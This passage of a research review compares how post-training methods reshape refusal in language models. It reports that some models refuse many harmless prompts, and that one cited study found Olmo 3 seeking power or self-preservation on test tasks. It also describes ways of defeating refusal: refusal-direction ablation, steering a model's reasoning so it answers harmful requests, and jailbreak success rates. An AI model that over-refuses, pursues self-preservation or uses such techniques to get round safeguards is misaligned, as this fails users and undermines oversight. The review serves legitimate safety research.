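| Mistral 7B | PPO | +14% | +48% | −32% |
| Distilled Qwen 7B | GRPO | +24% | +77% | −28% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | DPO | −1% | −16% | −11% |

The full results are less consistent. On College Math, GRPO slightly lowered DeepSeek-Math's activation intensity at three of the four lengths. DPO raised information complexity at every length on GSM8K but lowered it at three of the four on College Math. DPO's most consistent effect was to lower kurtosis, which it did in every comparison. So DPO also made the model rely less on a few dominant pathways, but it did not reliably make the pathways stronger or more varied.

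Zhang and colleagues attribute the difference to sampling. Online reinforcement learning trains a model on many of its own solutions to each problem, which may activate little-used pathways, while DPO mostly uses a fixed set of preference pairs. They also varied the sampling temperature, which controls how random the model's answers are during training, and the results fitted this explanation.

The evidence against DPO still comes from one model pair. That pair differs from the others in its starting model and training data, and each pair represents a single training run, so seed noise could also contribute to the result. A stronger test would apply DPO, PPO and GRPO to the same SFT model.

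These results are also weak evidence about RLHF for safety. All four models learned maths, and the PPO model's reward came from a network that scores the steps of a solution. Exploring several routes to a correct answer may well require more varied pathways. A refusal is often short and formulaic, so rewarding one may not have the same effect. Zhang and colleagues leave open-ended dialogue to future work.

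### Does DPO use fewer dimensions than RLHF?

*GRAFT*, an ICML 2026 paper, compares four instruction-tuned models with their preference-tuned versions on 20,439 prompts. It reports that DPO appears to work in a lower-dimensional subspace than RLHF, and presents this as an observation that needs causal tests.

Its measures concern torsion, or how much activations turn from one layer to the next. *MENTIS*, which uses the same benchmark and reports several of the same results, gives a definition. Let $C_\ell$ be a table of activations at layer $\ell$, with a row for each of $T$ tokens and the average row subtracted. Then:

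$$M_\ell = \frac{1}{T}\, C_\ell^{\top} C_{\ell+1}, \qquad S_\ell = \frac{M_\ell - M_\ell^{\top}}{2}$$

$M_\ell$ records how the dimensions of one layer vary with those of the next. If the next layer only multiplied every activation by the same number, $M_\ell$ would be symmetric and $S_\ell$ would be zero, so $S_\ell$ isolates the rotation. One torsion measure is the overall size of $S_\ell$, and another is how unevenly the rotation is spread across planes.

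*MENTIS* names its four model pairs and classes three (OLMo 2, Tülu 3 and Mistral) as DPO-style and one (Llama 3.1 8B) as RLHF-style. If *GRAFT* used the same pairs, as the matching results suggest, its contrast between DPO and RLHF depends on Llama alone. But Llama 3.1 Instruct is also a DPO model, so *GRAFT* would be comparing three DPO models with a fourth.

The Llama pair has other problems. *MENTIS* lists the same checkpoint, Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, as both the instruction-tuned and the preference-tuned model, and does the same for Mistral. Comparing a model with itself should produce almost no change in torsion (less than 0.0001 in the paper's control test), but the reported change for Llama is about 0.002. The list probably contains an error, so it is unclear which models the researchers compared. The layer with the largest change also varied between prompts in Llama, with a standard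 deviation of 13.4 layers out of 32, compared with 3.1 layers or less in the other pairs.

Between the released SFT and DPO checkpoints of OLMo 2, torsion increased by 0.0059 on safe prompts and by 0.0042 on unsafe ones. The other three pairs showed the same ordering. These changes are correlational and small relative to a starting level of almost 1, but they suggest that DPO affects how a model processes ordinary requests at least as much as how it processes harmful ones. A signature computed by comparing the two kinds of prompt would not show any change common to both.

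### Can probes recover the reward?

If RLHF teaches a model what people reward, its activations might contain an estimate of that reward. *Interpreting Learned Feedback Patterns in Large Language Models* (Marks, Abdullah et al., 2024) tests whether probes can recover the feedback from "learned feedback patterns", the activation patterns that tuning creates and that improve performance on the tuning task.

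In their PPO experiment, they trained three small models, with 70 to 160 million parameters, to continue film reviews positively. The reward came from VADER, a list of words that people had rated from −4 (very negative) to +4 (very positive). To calculate it, they added up the ratings of the words in a text, divided the sum by 5 and limited the result to between −10 and 10.

They then trained sparse autoencoders on the five MLP layers whose weights had changed most. A sparse autoencoder is a network that rewrites activations as a combination of a few active features, which are often easier to interpret. A probe used these features to estimate how positively or negatively the model represented individual words.

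The probes' estimates barely matched the VADER ratings in rank. The Kendall correlation, which is 1 for identical rankings and 0 for unrelated ones, was between 0.02 and 0.09, and only the 160-million-parameter model's result was statistically significant. The probes were much better at telling positive words from negative ones, with 76% to 92% correct. The GPT-Neo probe still scored "great" at 1.0, compared with a VADER rating of 3.1, and gave "precious" a negative score.

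Marks and colleagues also report probe accuracies of at least 99.8%, but for models trained with DPO. Four small models learned to be either helpful and harmless or, in a separate experiment, toxic. The probes distinguished texts the training would favour from texts it would discourage. The paper calls both its PPO and DPO experiments RLHF, so a reader could easily mistake these scores for evidence about reinforcement learning.

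The high accuracies don't show that the models learned the distinction during tuning either. A language model had rewritten the texts to be positive, neutral or negative, and each text's label depended on which version it was. A probe trained on the model before tuning might separate the versions just as well, but the baseline was an untrained probe. This is a serious gap, given how well probes detect harmful vocabulary in base models.

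In an ablation experiment on three PPO models, researchers removed features that GPT-4 had judged relevant to the task. The average reward fell from 1.95 to 1.69 in the largest model and from 2.07 to 1.96 in the smallest, but stayed at 1.43 in the third. This is some causal evidence that the features contribute to the rewarded behaviour in two of the models, though most of the reward remained without them.

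### Sparse changes to the weights

The methods differ more in how they change the weights. In *Reinforcement Learning Finetunes Small Subnetworks in Large Language Models*, Mukherjee, Yuan and colleagues (2025) compared released models before and after tuning. They found that 68.5% to 96% of weights stayed within 0.00001 of their original values after what they call reinforcement learning, compared with 6% to 15% after SFT.

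The study's category of reinforcement learning includes DPO and ORPO, so the result doesn't separate RLHF from preference tuning in general. DPO left 81.4% of the weights unchanged in Tülu 3 8B, and PPO left 80.8% unchanged in a Mistral model. The Mistral model is the only one in the comparison trained with PPO, and it was trained on maths.

The changes were sparse but not low-rank. In Tülu 3 8B, the rank of DPO's changes averaged 99.8% of the maximum. A matrix can have full rank with very few non-zero entries. For example, changing only the diagonal of a 4,096 × 4,096 matrix affects 0.024% of its weights but can give a change of full rank. High rank is also consistent with the finding that one direction described most of DPO's effect on activations in some models, because a full-rank change to the weights can push the activations for a particular set of prompts in much the same direction.

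Later work suggests that much of the sparsity comes from rounding. Models usually store weights in bfloat16, a format with few significant digits. The spacing between neighbouring values grows with the size of the weight, so Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *The Path Not Taken*, replaced Mukherjee and colleagues' fixed threshold with one that scales with each weight. They found that RLVR still left more weights unchanged than SFT did, at 36% to 92% compared with 0.6% to 18.8%. But most of the sparsity disappeared when they raised the learning rate, which sets the size of training steps.

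*Understanding and Exploiting Weight Update Sparsity for Communication-Efficient Distributed RL* (Miahi and Belilovsky, 2026) explains how this happens. In its GRPO runs on maths, about 99% of weights had a non-zero gradient at each step, yet about 99% looked unchanged after rounding. A change becomes visible only if it exceeds roughly 1/256 of the weight's size, or about 0.00008 for a weight of 0.02. At a typical learning rate of 0.000003, that could take around 26 steps in the same direction. Learning rates above about 0.000005 made training unstable in these runs, so reinforcement learning tends to stay in the range where most steps are too small to survive rounding.

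They also suggest that the pattern extends to RLHF with PPO, citing Mukherjee and colleagues. But the PPO model in that study is the maths model, so this is another case where results about reasoning are used in place of results about human preferences.

Rounding alone doesn't explain which weights change. Zhu and colleagues compared five RLVR runs that started from the same model but used different data and algorithms. Of the weights in one layer that changed in at least one of any two runs, 55% to 60% changed in both, compared with the 37% to 47% expected by chance. The changes also tended to avoid the weights that contribute most to each matrix's largest singular directions, along which the matrix amplifies its input most. SFT tended to change those weights. When the researchers rotated parts of the model without changing its outputs, the overlap beyond chance disappeared, which suggests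 that the pretrained weights help determine where the changes go.

Two training runs can change the same weights in different directions. The changes (1, 1, 0) and (1, −1, 0), for example, affect the same two weights but are at right angles. *Sparsity Curse* (2026) found that the weight changes in two reinforcement learning models were nearly at right angles in almost every layer, while SFT models changed in more similar directions. If RLHF for safety behaves similarly, two runs could refuse equally often and still differ considerably in their weights. Their refusal directions might still be similar, because different weight changes can have similar effects on activations.

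### The model's own samples may matter more than the reward

Mukherjee and colleagues found that the source of the training responses predicted sparsity, the share of weights left unchanged, better than the training method did. SFT on a maths model's own best answers, selected by rejection sampling, left about 90% of its weights unchanged. DPO on other models' responses left only about 7% of Zephyr's weights unchanged. Zephyr may have been unlikely to write those responses itself, and a model needs to change less to learn a response to which it already gives high probability.

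The learning rate could also explain some of these differences, since released models differ in both their data and their settings. But the rate doesn't have to differ between methods. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* reports that Meta used the same rate, 0.00001, for DPO on Llama 3 and for SFT on its largest models.

Shenfeld and colleagues tested the role of sampling more directly, though they measured forgetting rather than refusal. They trained Qwen 2.5 3B Instruct on maths, chemistry questions and tool use, with either SFT or GRPO. At similar performance on the new task, the GRPO models kept more of their earlier abilities. Forgetting depended closely on the KL divergence between the original and tuned models on the new task. The sparsity of the weight changes didn't consistently predict forgetting.

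Unlike SFT, GRPO trains on the model's own samples and penalises wrong answers. To separate the two effects, Shenfeld and colleagues tried a simpler form of reinforcement learning that reinforces correct answers without penalising wrong ones. This version also stayed close to the original model, so the samples seem to matter more than the penalties. In the digit experiment, SFT on the outputs of a network trained with reinforcement learning retained as much as reinforcement learning did. SFT retained even more when the labels were chosen to be as close as possible to the original network's outputs.

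This is a reason to doubt that using a reward is enough for RLHF to leave a distinctive mark on refusal. If the same principle applies here, SFT on a model's own well-chosen refusals could produce a similar signature, while DPO on another model's responses could produce a different one. We could then infer little about a model's signature from knowing that it was trained with RLHF. Llama 2-Chat 7B, which was trained to imitate a larger model's samples, would be closer to ordinary SFT than the larger model would be.

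## Which stage of a multi-stage pipeline changes the signal most?

In pipelines with public checkpoints, SFT usually makes the largest change to the internal directions that researchers have tracked, while DPO and reinforcement learning barely change them. Behavioural measures such as refusal rates and output diversity sometimes change more at DPO or later. But SFT also comes first in nearly every pipeline and uses the most data, so its large effect may not be due to the method itself.

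### SFT rotates the moral subspace, and later stages leave it there

The most detailed record comes from Olmo 3 7B. In *Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows*, Reblitz-Richardson compared how the model's refusal direction and a "moral subspace", which represents the moral content of a text, changed during training. Reblitz-Richardson built the subspace from three datasets of paired, similar texts, such as one in which a shopper returns extra change and one in which she only counts it. Each dataset gave a difference-in-means direction, and the subspace consists of all linear combinations of the three directions.

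Reblitz-Richardson tracked the subspace across 25 checkpoints. The subspace's cosine similarity to its final pretrained form was 0.869 at step 1,000 and 0.999 by the end of pretraining. SFT then lowered it to 0.757, a rotation of about 40 degrees. It was still 0.757 after DPO and stayed between 0.757 and 0.759 throughout reinforcement learning. A probe for moral content was 100% accurate at every checkpoint, so probe accuracy alone would not have revealed the rotation.

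Later stages can change a direction without changing its cosine with the base model's direction. Two directions that each have a cosine of 0.757 with a third can have a cosine as low as 0.15 with each other. Comparing the tuned checkpoints directly would reveal such a change. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) does this for a probe that detects whether a model is being tested. In both the 7B and 32B versions of Olmo 3, the probe directions after SFT, after DPO and in the final Think model had cosines of at least 0.998 with each other. Their cosine with the base model's direction was 0.72 at 7B and 0.83 at 32B. Maruyama and Pace's harm directions also stayed close together after SFT.

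The refusal direction in OLMo 2 1B was similarly stable. Labunets found that its length and the spread of activations around it were about the same at every checkpoint from SFT onward, although refusal seems to depend more on the direction after DPO.

SFT also had the largest effect on a different ability, keeping track of information given earlier in a prompt. *Decodable In-Context State and Model Output Across Training* (2026) reports that probe accuracy in OLMo 2 7B rose from 78.7% to 95.3% at SFT and then levelled off. The model's recall failures fell from 194 to 58 out of 400 at SFT, then to 49 after DPO and 48 after RLVR.

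Measures of a single direction or probe can miss broader changes. *Tracing the Representation Geometry of Language Models from Pretraining to Post-training* (2025) measures how many dimensions the activations effectively use in Tülu 3.1, a later version of Tülu 3. That number fell steadily during RLVR, but not during SFT or DPO. So reinforcement learning can change a model's activations considerably even if the directions above barely change.

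### The refusal direction has only a weak precursor

Reblitz-Richardson computed refusal directions in the base and Instruct versions of Olmo 3 7B, at a template token just before the answer. The two directions had a cosine similarity of 0.155, so the base direction accounts for about 2.4% of the Instruct direction's squared length. Within each model, directions computed from random halves of the 800 prompts agreed almost perfectly, so estimation error can't explain the low similarity.

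Whether 0.155 is more than chance depends on the null, the range of values that unrelated directions would produce. If every direction were equally likely, the average magnitude of the cosine would be 0.012. But activations vary much more along some directions than others, which can make unrelated directions look similar. In Qwen 2.5 7B, one dimension accounts for 59% of the variance. Two directions that each have 59% of their squared length along that dimension have a cosine of about 0.59 or −0.59, even if they have nothing else in common.

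Reblitz-Richardson therefore drew random directions with the same pattern of variation as the model's activations, and 95% of the resulting cosines were below 0.070. The measured cosine of 0.155 between the base and Instruct directions is 13 times the simple chance level but only about twice this stricter threshold, so the base model has only a weak precursor of the refusal direction. Over 13 checkpoints late in pretraining, the base direction settled into its final form without moving towards the Instruct direction, and the cosine between them stayed between 0.139 and 0.155.

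Reblitz-Richardson contrasts this 0.155 with the moral subspace's 0.999 and concludes that post-training builds the refusal direction almost from scratch. The fairer comparison is with 0.757, since 0.999 describes the moral subspace before any tuning. Even that comparison is imperfect, because the moral directions are averaged over the words of a text, while the refusal direction comes from a template token, whose role chat tuning is especially likely to change. The 0.155 also comes from comparing only the two ends of the pipeline, so it can't show which stage built the direction. Labunets' results suggest SFT, but they come from a smaller model of an earlier generation.

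### Refusal in Olmo 3 depends on a narrow harm signal

Reblitz-Richardson also tested which information the refusal decision uses. The test used pairs of closely matched requests, such as one for help embezzling an employer's funds and one for help managing them honestly. Activation patching between the two requests in a pair shifts the model's activation along the refusal direction. Reblitz-Richardson then repeated the patch with only the part of the activation that lies within $k$ moral directions, and calculated

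$$R(k) = \frac{\text{shift from the restricted patch}}{\text{shift from the full patch}}$$

In the original run with 23 pairs, the full patch shifted the activation by 0.083 along the refusal direction. A patch restricted to the three-dimensional moral subspace shifted it by 0.028, or 0.34 times the full patch's shift. Patching along three random directions had almost no effect.

The same calculation works for a direction that separates approving from disapproving moral judgements. With 1, 3, 8 and 16 moral directions, the ratio for judgement rose from 0.05 to 0.46, 0.59 and 0.66. The ratio for refusal, on 42 pairs, was 0.03, 0.27, 0.22 and 0.24. A single harmfulness direction gave 0.33 for refusal, more than all 16 moral directions together. Refusal therefore seems to depend on whether a request looks harmful, and only a little on the moral information behind the model's judgements.

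This evidence comes from one model and a small sample. The 95% confidence interval for the difference between judgement and refusal runs from −0.07 to 0.39, and Reblitz-Richardson estimates that it would take about 140 pairs to settle whether the two differ. The experiment also measured a shift in activations, not the number of refusals. Olmo 3 rarely refused the kind of request in these pairs. On a scale of increasingly harmful requests with similar wording, it refused only about 17% of those at the most harmful level.

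The effect of ablation also depended on the method. When Reblitz-Richardson edited one layer's weights so that the layer no longer wrote along the refusal direction, refusals of harmful requests fell from 57.5% to zero. Subtracting the direction from one layer's output raised refusals from 62% to 78%, with 33 of 100 requests changing from an answer to a refusal and 17 changing the other way. Studies that compare checkpoints therefore need to use the same intervention on each.

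Other model families gave different results. The table shows the ratios for the moral directions and for the harm direction alone.

| Model | Refusal, moral directions | Refusal, harm direction | Judgement, moral directions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Olmo 3 7B, layer 16 | 0.24 | 0.33 | 0.66 |
| Olmo 3 7B, layer 12 | 0.43 | – | 0.53 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, layer 12 | 0.85 | 0.59 | 0.79 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 0.54 | 0.38 | 0.66 |

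Llama uses moral information about as much when refusing as when judging. Editing one layer's weights lowered Llama's refusals only from 90% to 47.5% and reduced its accuracy on moral judgements from 75% to 60%. Du and colleagues' ablation lowered Llama's refusals to 1%, so the one-layer edit may have been too weak. Qwen's refusals seem to use more than the harm direction, but 19 pairs were too few to show how much more. The contrast between Olmo and Llama depends on the layer, since Olmo's gap between refusal and judgement is only 0.10 at layer 12.

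No such patching test was run on OpenAI's GPT-OSS 20B, which reasons before it answers. Its refusal direction correlated with harmfulness, but ablating any single direction either had little effect or made the output incoherent. The model's reasoning could change its decision. When Reblitz-Richardson started that reasoning with an argument that the request was harmful, the model refused all seven harmless requests. When the reasoning started with an argument that the request was acceptable, the model answered six of ten harmful ones.

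These four models differ in pretraining, size and architecture as well as tuning, so comparing them can't show whether a particular pipeline makes refusal depend on harm alone.

### Refusal rates can change more after SFT

In *How Safety Training Suppresses Cultural Knowledge in LLMs*, Zahraei, Tur and colleagues (2026) measured refusal at every training stage of Olmo 3 32B. They asked the model 29 survey questions on topics such as gender equality and religious tolerance, telling it to answer as a citizen of one of 16 countries in the Middle East and North Africa. The base model declined to give an answer on the survey's scale 20.5% of the time. The rate fell to 9.3% after SFT, then rose to 18.6% after DPO and 35.7% after RLVR. When the model did answer, its agreement with the human survey results improved between SFT and DPO and then barely changed, so the extra refusals don't seem to reflect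 a loss of knowledge.

Human annotators checked 500 responses labelled as refusals, drawn from all the models in the study, and found that 27% contained an answer. Correcting for this slightly increased the gap between sensitive and ordinary questions in the DPO and final versions of Olmo 3 32B, so mislabelling probably doesn't explain the rise. These are also opinion-survey questions, and a model can become more cautious about them without refusing more requests for dangerous help.

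Zahraei and colleagues attribute the refusals to preference tuning, partly because of a feature they found in Tülu 3 8B. The feature was active on 28.6% of the sensitive questions and none of the ordinary ones. Switching it off changed the predicted answers to sensitive questions in both the DPO checkpoint and the final model. But SFT could have created the feature, and it would still be present in both. The effect was also inconsistent, since the predicted answer rose with only 16 of the 30 sparse autoencoders trained on the final model. The feature had no reliable counterpart in Olmo or Llama.

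DPO can also make a model refuse less. When prompts in one group asked Olmo 3 7B to play a harmful role, *Probe-Based Data Attribution* (2026) found that it responded harmfully 39.3% of the time after SFT and 70.0% after DPO. The paper selected this group because DPO had changed the model's response to it, so the average effect on role-play prompts is probably smaller. Still, Tülu 3's safety scores also fell in the stages after SFT. DPO's effect on refusal varies, even within one family of models.

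Comparing only the end of each stage can hide changes within it. *Questioning Instrumental Convergence in RLVR* (2026) tests Olmo 3 on 76 tasks for signs of instrumental convergence, the tendency to pursue things like power or self-preservation because they help with many goals. The rate of this behaviour rose from 25% after SFT to 38% after DPO and 46% at step 200 of RLVR, then fell to about 12% in the final model. Comparing only the DPO and final checkpoints would miss the rise early in RLVR.

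### The stage that narrows outputs most varies

Tuned models also give less varied answers than base models. Yang (2026), in *Beyond Surface Alignment*, measured this with the branching factor, roughly the number of plausible next tokens at each step:

$$B = \exp\!\left(\frac{H(Y_{1:N}\mid x)}{N}\right)$$

$H$ is the entropy, or uncertainty, of the whole response $Y$ to a prompt $x$, and $N$ is its length in tokens. If the model always chose among four equally likely tokens, $B$ would be 4.

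Whether SFT or DPO has the larger effect can differ even within one model family. On a story-writing task, SFT lowered the branching factor of OLMo 2 7B by 42.3%, and DPO lowered it by 20.5%. In the 13B model, SFT lowered it by 14.9% and DPO by 25.6%.

Yang also measured a separate set of public checkpoints that includes PPO. SFT reduced the branching factor from 4.05 to 2.35. Starting from the SFT model, DPO reduced it to 2.17 and PPO to 2.19, so RLHF narrowed the outputs about as much as DPO did. Iterative DPO, which collects new preference pairs from the updated model, preserved more variety. Yang suggests this is because it trains on fresh samples, and describes DPO and PPO as offline methods. But PPO normally trains on fresh samples too, so fresh samples alone can't explain the difference.

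This narrowing could matter for refusal, since Labunets' ablations worked better on refusals with similar openings. If DPO makes a model's refusals more uniform, it could make them depend more on one direction without moving that direction, as seems to have happened in OLMo 2 1B. This is a guess, since none of these studies counted the distinct refusal openings at each stage.

Olmo 3 7B provides the strongest evidence that the training method doesn't determine the size of the change. *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* measures how much 16 responses to the same prompt differ in meaning, across 15 tasks. The table shows the change at each stage in percentage points of the base model's diversity.

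| Pipeline | SFT | DPO | Reinforcement learning | Diversity left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Think | −62 | −4 | +4 | 38% |
| Instruct | −38 | −23 | −5 | 34% |
| RL-Zero | – | – | −7 | 93% |

Think and Instruct use the same three methods but lose diversity at different stages. Think's SFT data came from just two models, and SFT reduced diversity to 38% of the base model's level. Instruct's SFT started from the Think SFT model, used data from a wider range of sources, and raised diversity to 62%.

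### Does SFT change most because it comes first?

A base model has to learn a great deal to become an assistant, and it will learn most of this in whichever training stage comes first. If each stage closes 70% of the remaining gap between the model's current and desired behaviour, the first stage closes 70% of the original gap, the second 21% and the third about 6%, even though all three are equally effective. The pattern in the Olmo directions looks much like this.

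The stages also use different amounts of data. Olmo 3 Think was trained on about 2.3 million SFT examples, 200,000 DPO pairs and 105,000 prompts for reinforcement learning. Olmo 3 Instruct starts from the Think SFT model and trains on another 2.2 million SFT examples, so comparing its SFT checkpoint with the base model measures the combined effect of two rounds of SFT.

Some of the difference could still come from the methods themselves. DPO's loss uses a reference model to discourage large changes, while ordinary SFT doesn't. Coming first also isn't always enough to cause a large change, since RL-Zero applied reinforcement learning directly to the base model and preserved 93% of its diversity. However, RL-Zero's rewards covered a limited set of tasks, and its training didn't include the broad mixture of conversations that SFT uses.

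Existing pipelines make it hard to tell whether a stage's effect comes from its method or its place in the order. In *Represented but misread*, Laubrock (2026) studied how models judge whether a person or an AI wrote a German text. In two models with checkpoints from each stage, these judgements changed most during SFT. Laubrock also examined Apertus 1.5, whose developers put reinforcement learning before DPO, but SFT still came first.

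Laubrock's training experiment shows how much the data can matter when the method stays the same. Adding 2,000 correctly labelled judgements about news texts to otherwise identical SFT data improved the model's answers on newspaper and textbook passages. But on chat messages, the model then tended to mistake human writing for AI writing and vice versa. Probe results on the texts themselves changed little, so the extra examples mainly affected how the model used information it already represented.

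Reversing the stages could separate the effects of order and method. Starting from one base model, researchers could train one copy with SFT then DPO and another with DPO then SFT, using the same prompts and preferred responses. After each stage, they would measure the refusal direction, the effect of ablating it and the refusal rate. If the first stage caused the larger change in both copies, order would be the better explanation. If SFT caused the larger change in both, the method would matter more, provided that both stages had similar amounts of training.

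Running DPO first may not work for a full assistant, since Tunstall and colleagues' base model couldn't learn from it. But Lee and colleagues used DPO directly on base models to reduce toxicity, so it might work for a narrow set of refusals. A more practical test would run SFT first, then train one copy of the model with DPO and another with more SFT on the preferred responses. If the second round of SFT moved the refusal direction as little as DPO did, SFT probably has a large effect in existing pipelines because it comes first.

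## Does the signal change when only the training objective changes?

Tuning the same base model with different methods gives it different refusal directions. In the most direct comparison, though, the largest difference came from adding written reasoning to the training examples, which changes the data but not the loss function. The controlled experiments leave out RLHF, so they mostly compare SFT with preference methods that use a fixed dataset.

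### Three methods on the same base models

In *Beyond Shallow Alignment*, Nguyen, Dras and Naseem tuned the base versions of Llama 3.1 8B, Gemma 2 9B and Qwen3 8B to refuse harmful requests. They trained three copies of each model with matched settings: one with ordinary SFT, one with ORPO and one with reasoning-augmented SFT (reasoning SFT). In reasoning SFT, the example answers begin with reasoning, such as an explanation of why a request is harmful.

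ORPO adds a comparison to the SFT loss. For a preferred response $y_w$ and a rejected response $y_l$, the loss is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{ORPO}} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{SFT}}(y_w) - \lambda \log \sigma\!\left(\log \frac{\text{odds}(y_w)}{\text{odds}(y_l)}\right), \qquad \text{odds}(y) = \frac{P(y)}{1-P(y)}$$

$P(y)$ is the probability the model gives to the response, averaged over its tokens, and $\lambda$ is the weight of the comparison, which Nguyen and colleagues set to 0.1. ORPO therefore still trains the model to imitate the preferred responses at full strength, which is a reason to expect its models to resemble SFT models. Unlike DPO, ORPO has no reference model to keep the model's weights near their starting point.

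The reasoning examples came from *Alignment-Weighted DPO* (2026). Hu, Datla and colleagues suspected that models refuse harmful requests by recognising their surface features, without working out why the requests are harmful. To test this, they disabled the attention heads in the first 11 layers that best distinguished true from false answers to reasoning problems. The accuracy of probes for correct reasoning fell from just over 60% to about 50%, which is chance, while probes for safe and unsafe answers stayed near 100%.

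Hu and colleagues conclude that refusal doesn't depend on reasoning. The probes support this only weakly because the reasoning probe was not far above chance to begin with. The safety probe was also nearly perfect from the earliest layers, where it may have detected vocabulary, as Maruyama and Pace's direction probably did in an untrained network.

Their training results are stronger. On Llama 2 7B, jailbreaks succeeded 26.0% of the time on average after SFT with ordinary safety examples, and 7.6% after SFT with reasoning added. Scores on general tasks were almost the same, at 43.8% and 44.1%.

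### Reasoning changes the refusal direction most

Nguyen and colleagues computed refusal directions at every layer from 256 pairs of harmful and harmless prompts. In all three model families, each tuning method moved the refusal direction away from the base model's and from those of the other two methods. The SFT and ORPO directions stayed closer to each other than either was to the reasoning SFT direction. In Gemma, the cosine similarity between SFT and ORPO fell only from 0.8 to 0.72 in the late layers.

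The study concludes that the training method, and not just the data, reshapes refusal. But its most consistent difference is between SFT and reasoning SFT, which minimise the same loss on different text, so that difference is an effect of data. Only the smaller difference between SFT and ORPO could reflect the objective, and those two methods also used different data.

The measurement may exaggerate the effect of reasoning in Gemma and Qwen. At the end of the prompt, their SFT and ORPO versions are about to refuse, but their reasoning SFT versions write out their reasoning first. This can't be the whole explanation, because after reasoning SFT Llama often refused direct requests immediately, and its direction still differed. Qwen also had a special thinking mode enabled for reasoning SFT and disabled for the other two methods.

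The directions depend little on the choice of prompts. Directions computed from resampled prompts had cosine similarities above 0.9, except in the early and middle layers of the tuned Qwen models, where they were 0.7 to 0.8. But each model comes from a single training run, so part of the gap between SFT and ORPO could be due to the random seed.

The methods also differed in where the signal was strongest. Activations grow longer in later layers, so Nguyen and colleagues divided the length of each direction by the average activation length at that layer. After SFT and ORPO, this relative length peaked at layers 22 to 27 of Llama's 32 and layers 22 to 30 of Qwen's 36. After reasoning SFT, it rose gradually in both models without a sharp peak. The pattern was different in Gemma, where the ORPO direction was strongest in late layers and the reasoning SFT direction had two peaks, at layers 24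 to 26 and 36 to 37.

### Which parts of the model produce the refusal

To find out what refusal depends on, Nguyen and colleagues copied activations from a harmless prompt into the run on a harmful one. Let $D$ be the model's raw score for the likeliest refusal token minus its score for the likeliest compliance token. The effect of a patch is

$$\Delta = \frac{D_{\text{patched}} - D_{\text{harmful}}}{D_{\text{harmless}} - D_{\text{harmful}}}$$

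Suppose $D$ is 4 on the harmful prompt and −6 on the harmless one. If patching one MLP block lowers it from 4 to 1, the effect is −3/−10, or 0.3, and the block was promoting refusal. If patching raises $D$ to 7, the effect is −0.3, and the block was suppressing refusal.

Patching whole layers had the largest effect late in the model under every method, which is unsurprising because the residual stream near the end already contains most of what determines the next token. The researchers then looked inside the five layers with the largest effects.

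In Llama, the most important components shifted from attention heads to MLP blocks. After SFT, the largest effect came from head 25 in layer 30, at −0.33. After reasoning SFT, it came from the MLP in layer 31, at 0.90, and after ORPO the effect was spread over several MLPs. Head 25's effect shrank to −0.20 after reasoning SFT and −0.15 after ORPO. Because its effect is negative throughout, the SFT model's most influential component works against refusal, so this result does not show that refusal is concentrated in one head.

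The shift didn't occur in the other two families. In Gemma, every component tested promoted refusal after either SFT or ORPO, by 0.24 to 0.47. After reasoning SFT, the layer 39 MLP suppressed refusal (−0.44), while the layer 37 MLP promoted it (0.25). Qwen relied mainly on MLPs under all three methods.

In Nguyen and colleagues' view, reasoning SFT produces a distinct kind of circuit (a set of components that work together) in all three architectures. These circuits have little in common except that they rely on MLPs, and Qwen's circuits do so under every training method. The dominant MLP after reasoning SFT promotes refusal in Llama but suppresses it in Gemma and Qwen. The evidence for a distinct refusal direction is more consistent than the evidence for a distinct circuit.

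### Attack success and over-refusal

The behavioural differences were large. The table shows how often attacks succeeded on 2,000 WildJailbreak prompts, which disguise harmful requests, and on 420 StrongREJECT prompts covering direct requests and six kinds of jailbreak. XSTest measures over-refusal, the share of 250 harmless but alarming-sounding prompts that a model refuses.

| Model | Measure | Base | SFT | Reasoning SFT | ORPO |
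|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | WildJailbreak attacks | 55.5% | 47.8% | 45.3% | 21.8% |
| | StrongREJECT attacks | 65.5% | 34.3% | 6.7% | 1.2% |
| | XSTest over-refusal | 6.0% | 59.6% | 42.8% | 34.4% |
| Gemma 2 9B | WildJailbreak attacks | 59.1% | 44.2% | 38.6% | 3.4% |
| | StrongREJECT attacks | 72.1% | 31.0% | 7.9% | 0.0% |
| | XSTest over-refusal | 0.4% | 36.0% | 0.8% | 31.6% |
| Qwen3 8B | WildJailbreak attacks | 51.2% | 35.3% | 36.6% | 18.8% |
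| | StrongREJECT attacks | 33.3% | 7.4% | 4.3% | 3.8% |
| | XSTest over-refusal | 17.2% | 62.4% | 24.0% | 32.0% |

ORPO had the lowest attack success in all six comparisons, though its lead over reasoning SFT on Qwen's StrongREJECT score is too small to matter. SFT had the highest over-refusal in every model family. These results contradict Nguyen and colleagues' own appendix, which says that reasoning SFT reduced attack success the most and that ORPO had the highest over-refusal in Gemma.

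ORPO's advantage may come from its data. The two SFT methods used 16,000 everyday instructions from Alpaca and 4,000 prompts from BeaverTails, a safety dataset. ORPO needs a rejected response for every prompt, so the researchers built a separate set of 11,179 prompts, apparently all from BeaverTails. If so, ORPO trained on nearly three times as many safety prompts as SFT did and none of the everyday instructions. Over three passes through the data, it also trained for fewer steps, about 262 compared with 469 for SFT.

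The proportion of safety data can greatly change how often a model refuses, even when the training method stays the same. Zbib, Bazzi and Mohanna (2026), in *Arabic Safety Alignment as Selective Refusal*, tuned five Arabic-capable chat models and tested them on 12,077 Arabic prompts. Every model refused more than 80% of harmless prompts within 30 steps of SFT on refusals alone. For ALLaM 7B, reducing refusals from 30% to 5% of the training examples lowered over-refusal from 28.1% to 17.7%, while refusals of harmful prompts fell only from 94.7% to 92.4%.

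A larger share of safety data could therefore explain why attacks on the ORPO models failed so often. It doesn't easily explain why these models refused fewer harmless prompts than the SFT models, unless many of the preferred responses were safe answers instead of refusals.

ORPO also had a modest advantage in *Objective Matters* (Vennemeyer, Pandey and colleagues, 2026), which took chat models that already refused harmful requests and tuned them on harmless tasks with six objectives. After training on maths problems, jailbreaks on Llama 3.1 8B Instruct succeeded 6.8% of the time with ORPO, 8.5% with SFT and 9.1% with DPO, averaged over different amounts of training. The gap was wider with more training. On engineering, legal and cybersecurity tasks, the averages for these three methods were all between 10.9% and 12.4%, with margins of error of nearly 2 points.

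Vennemeyer and colleagues describe their data as fixed, but they included unsafe answers among the rejected responses for DPO and ORPO. They did not use those answers for SFT, so their comparison has the same limitation as Jain and colleagues' comparison of SFT and DPO.

### Do the circuits explain the vulnerabilities?

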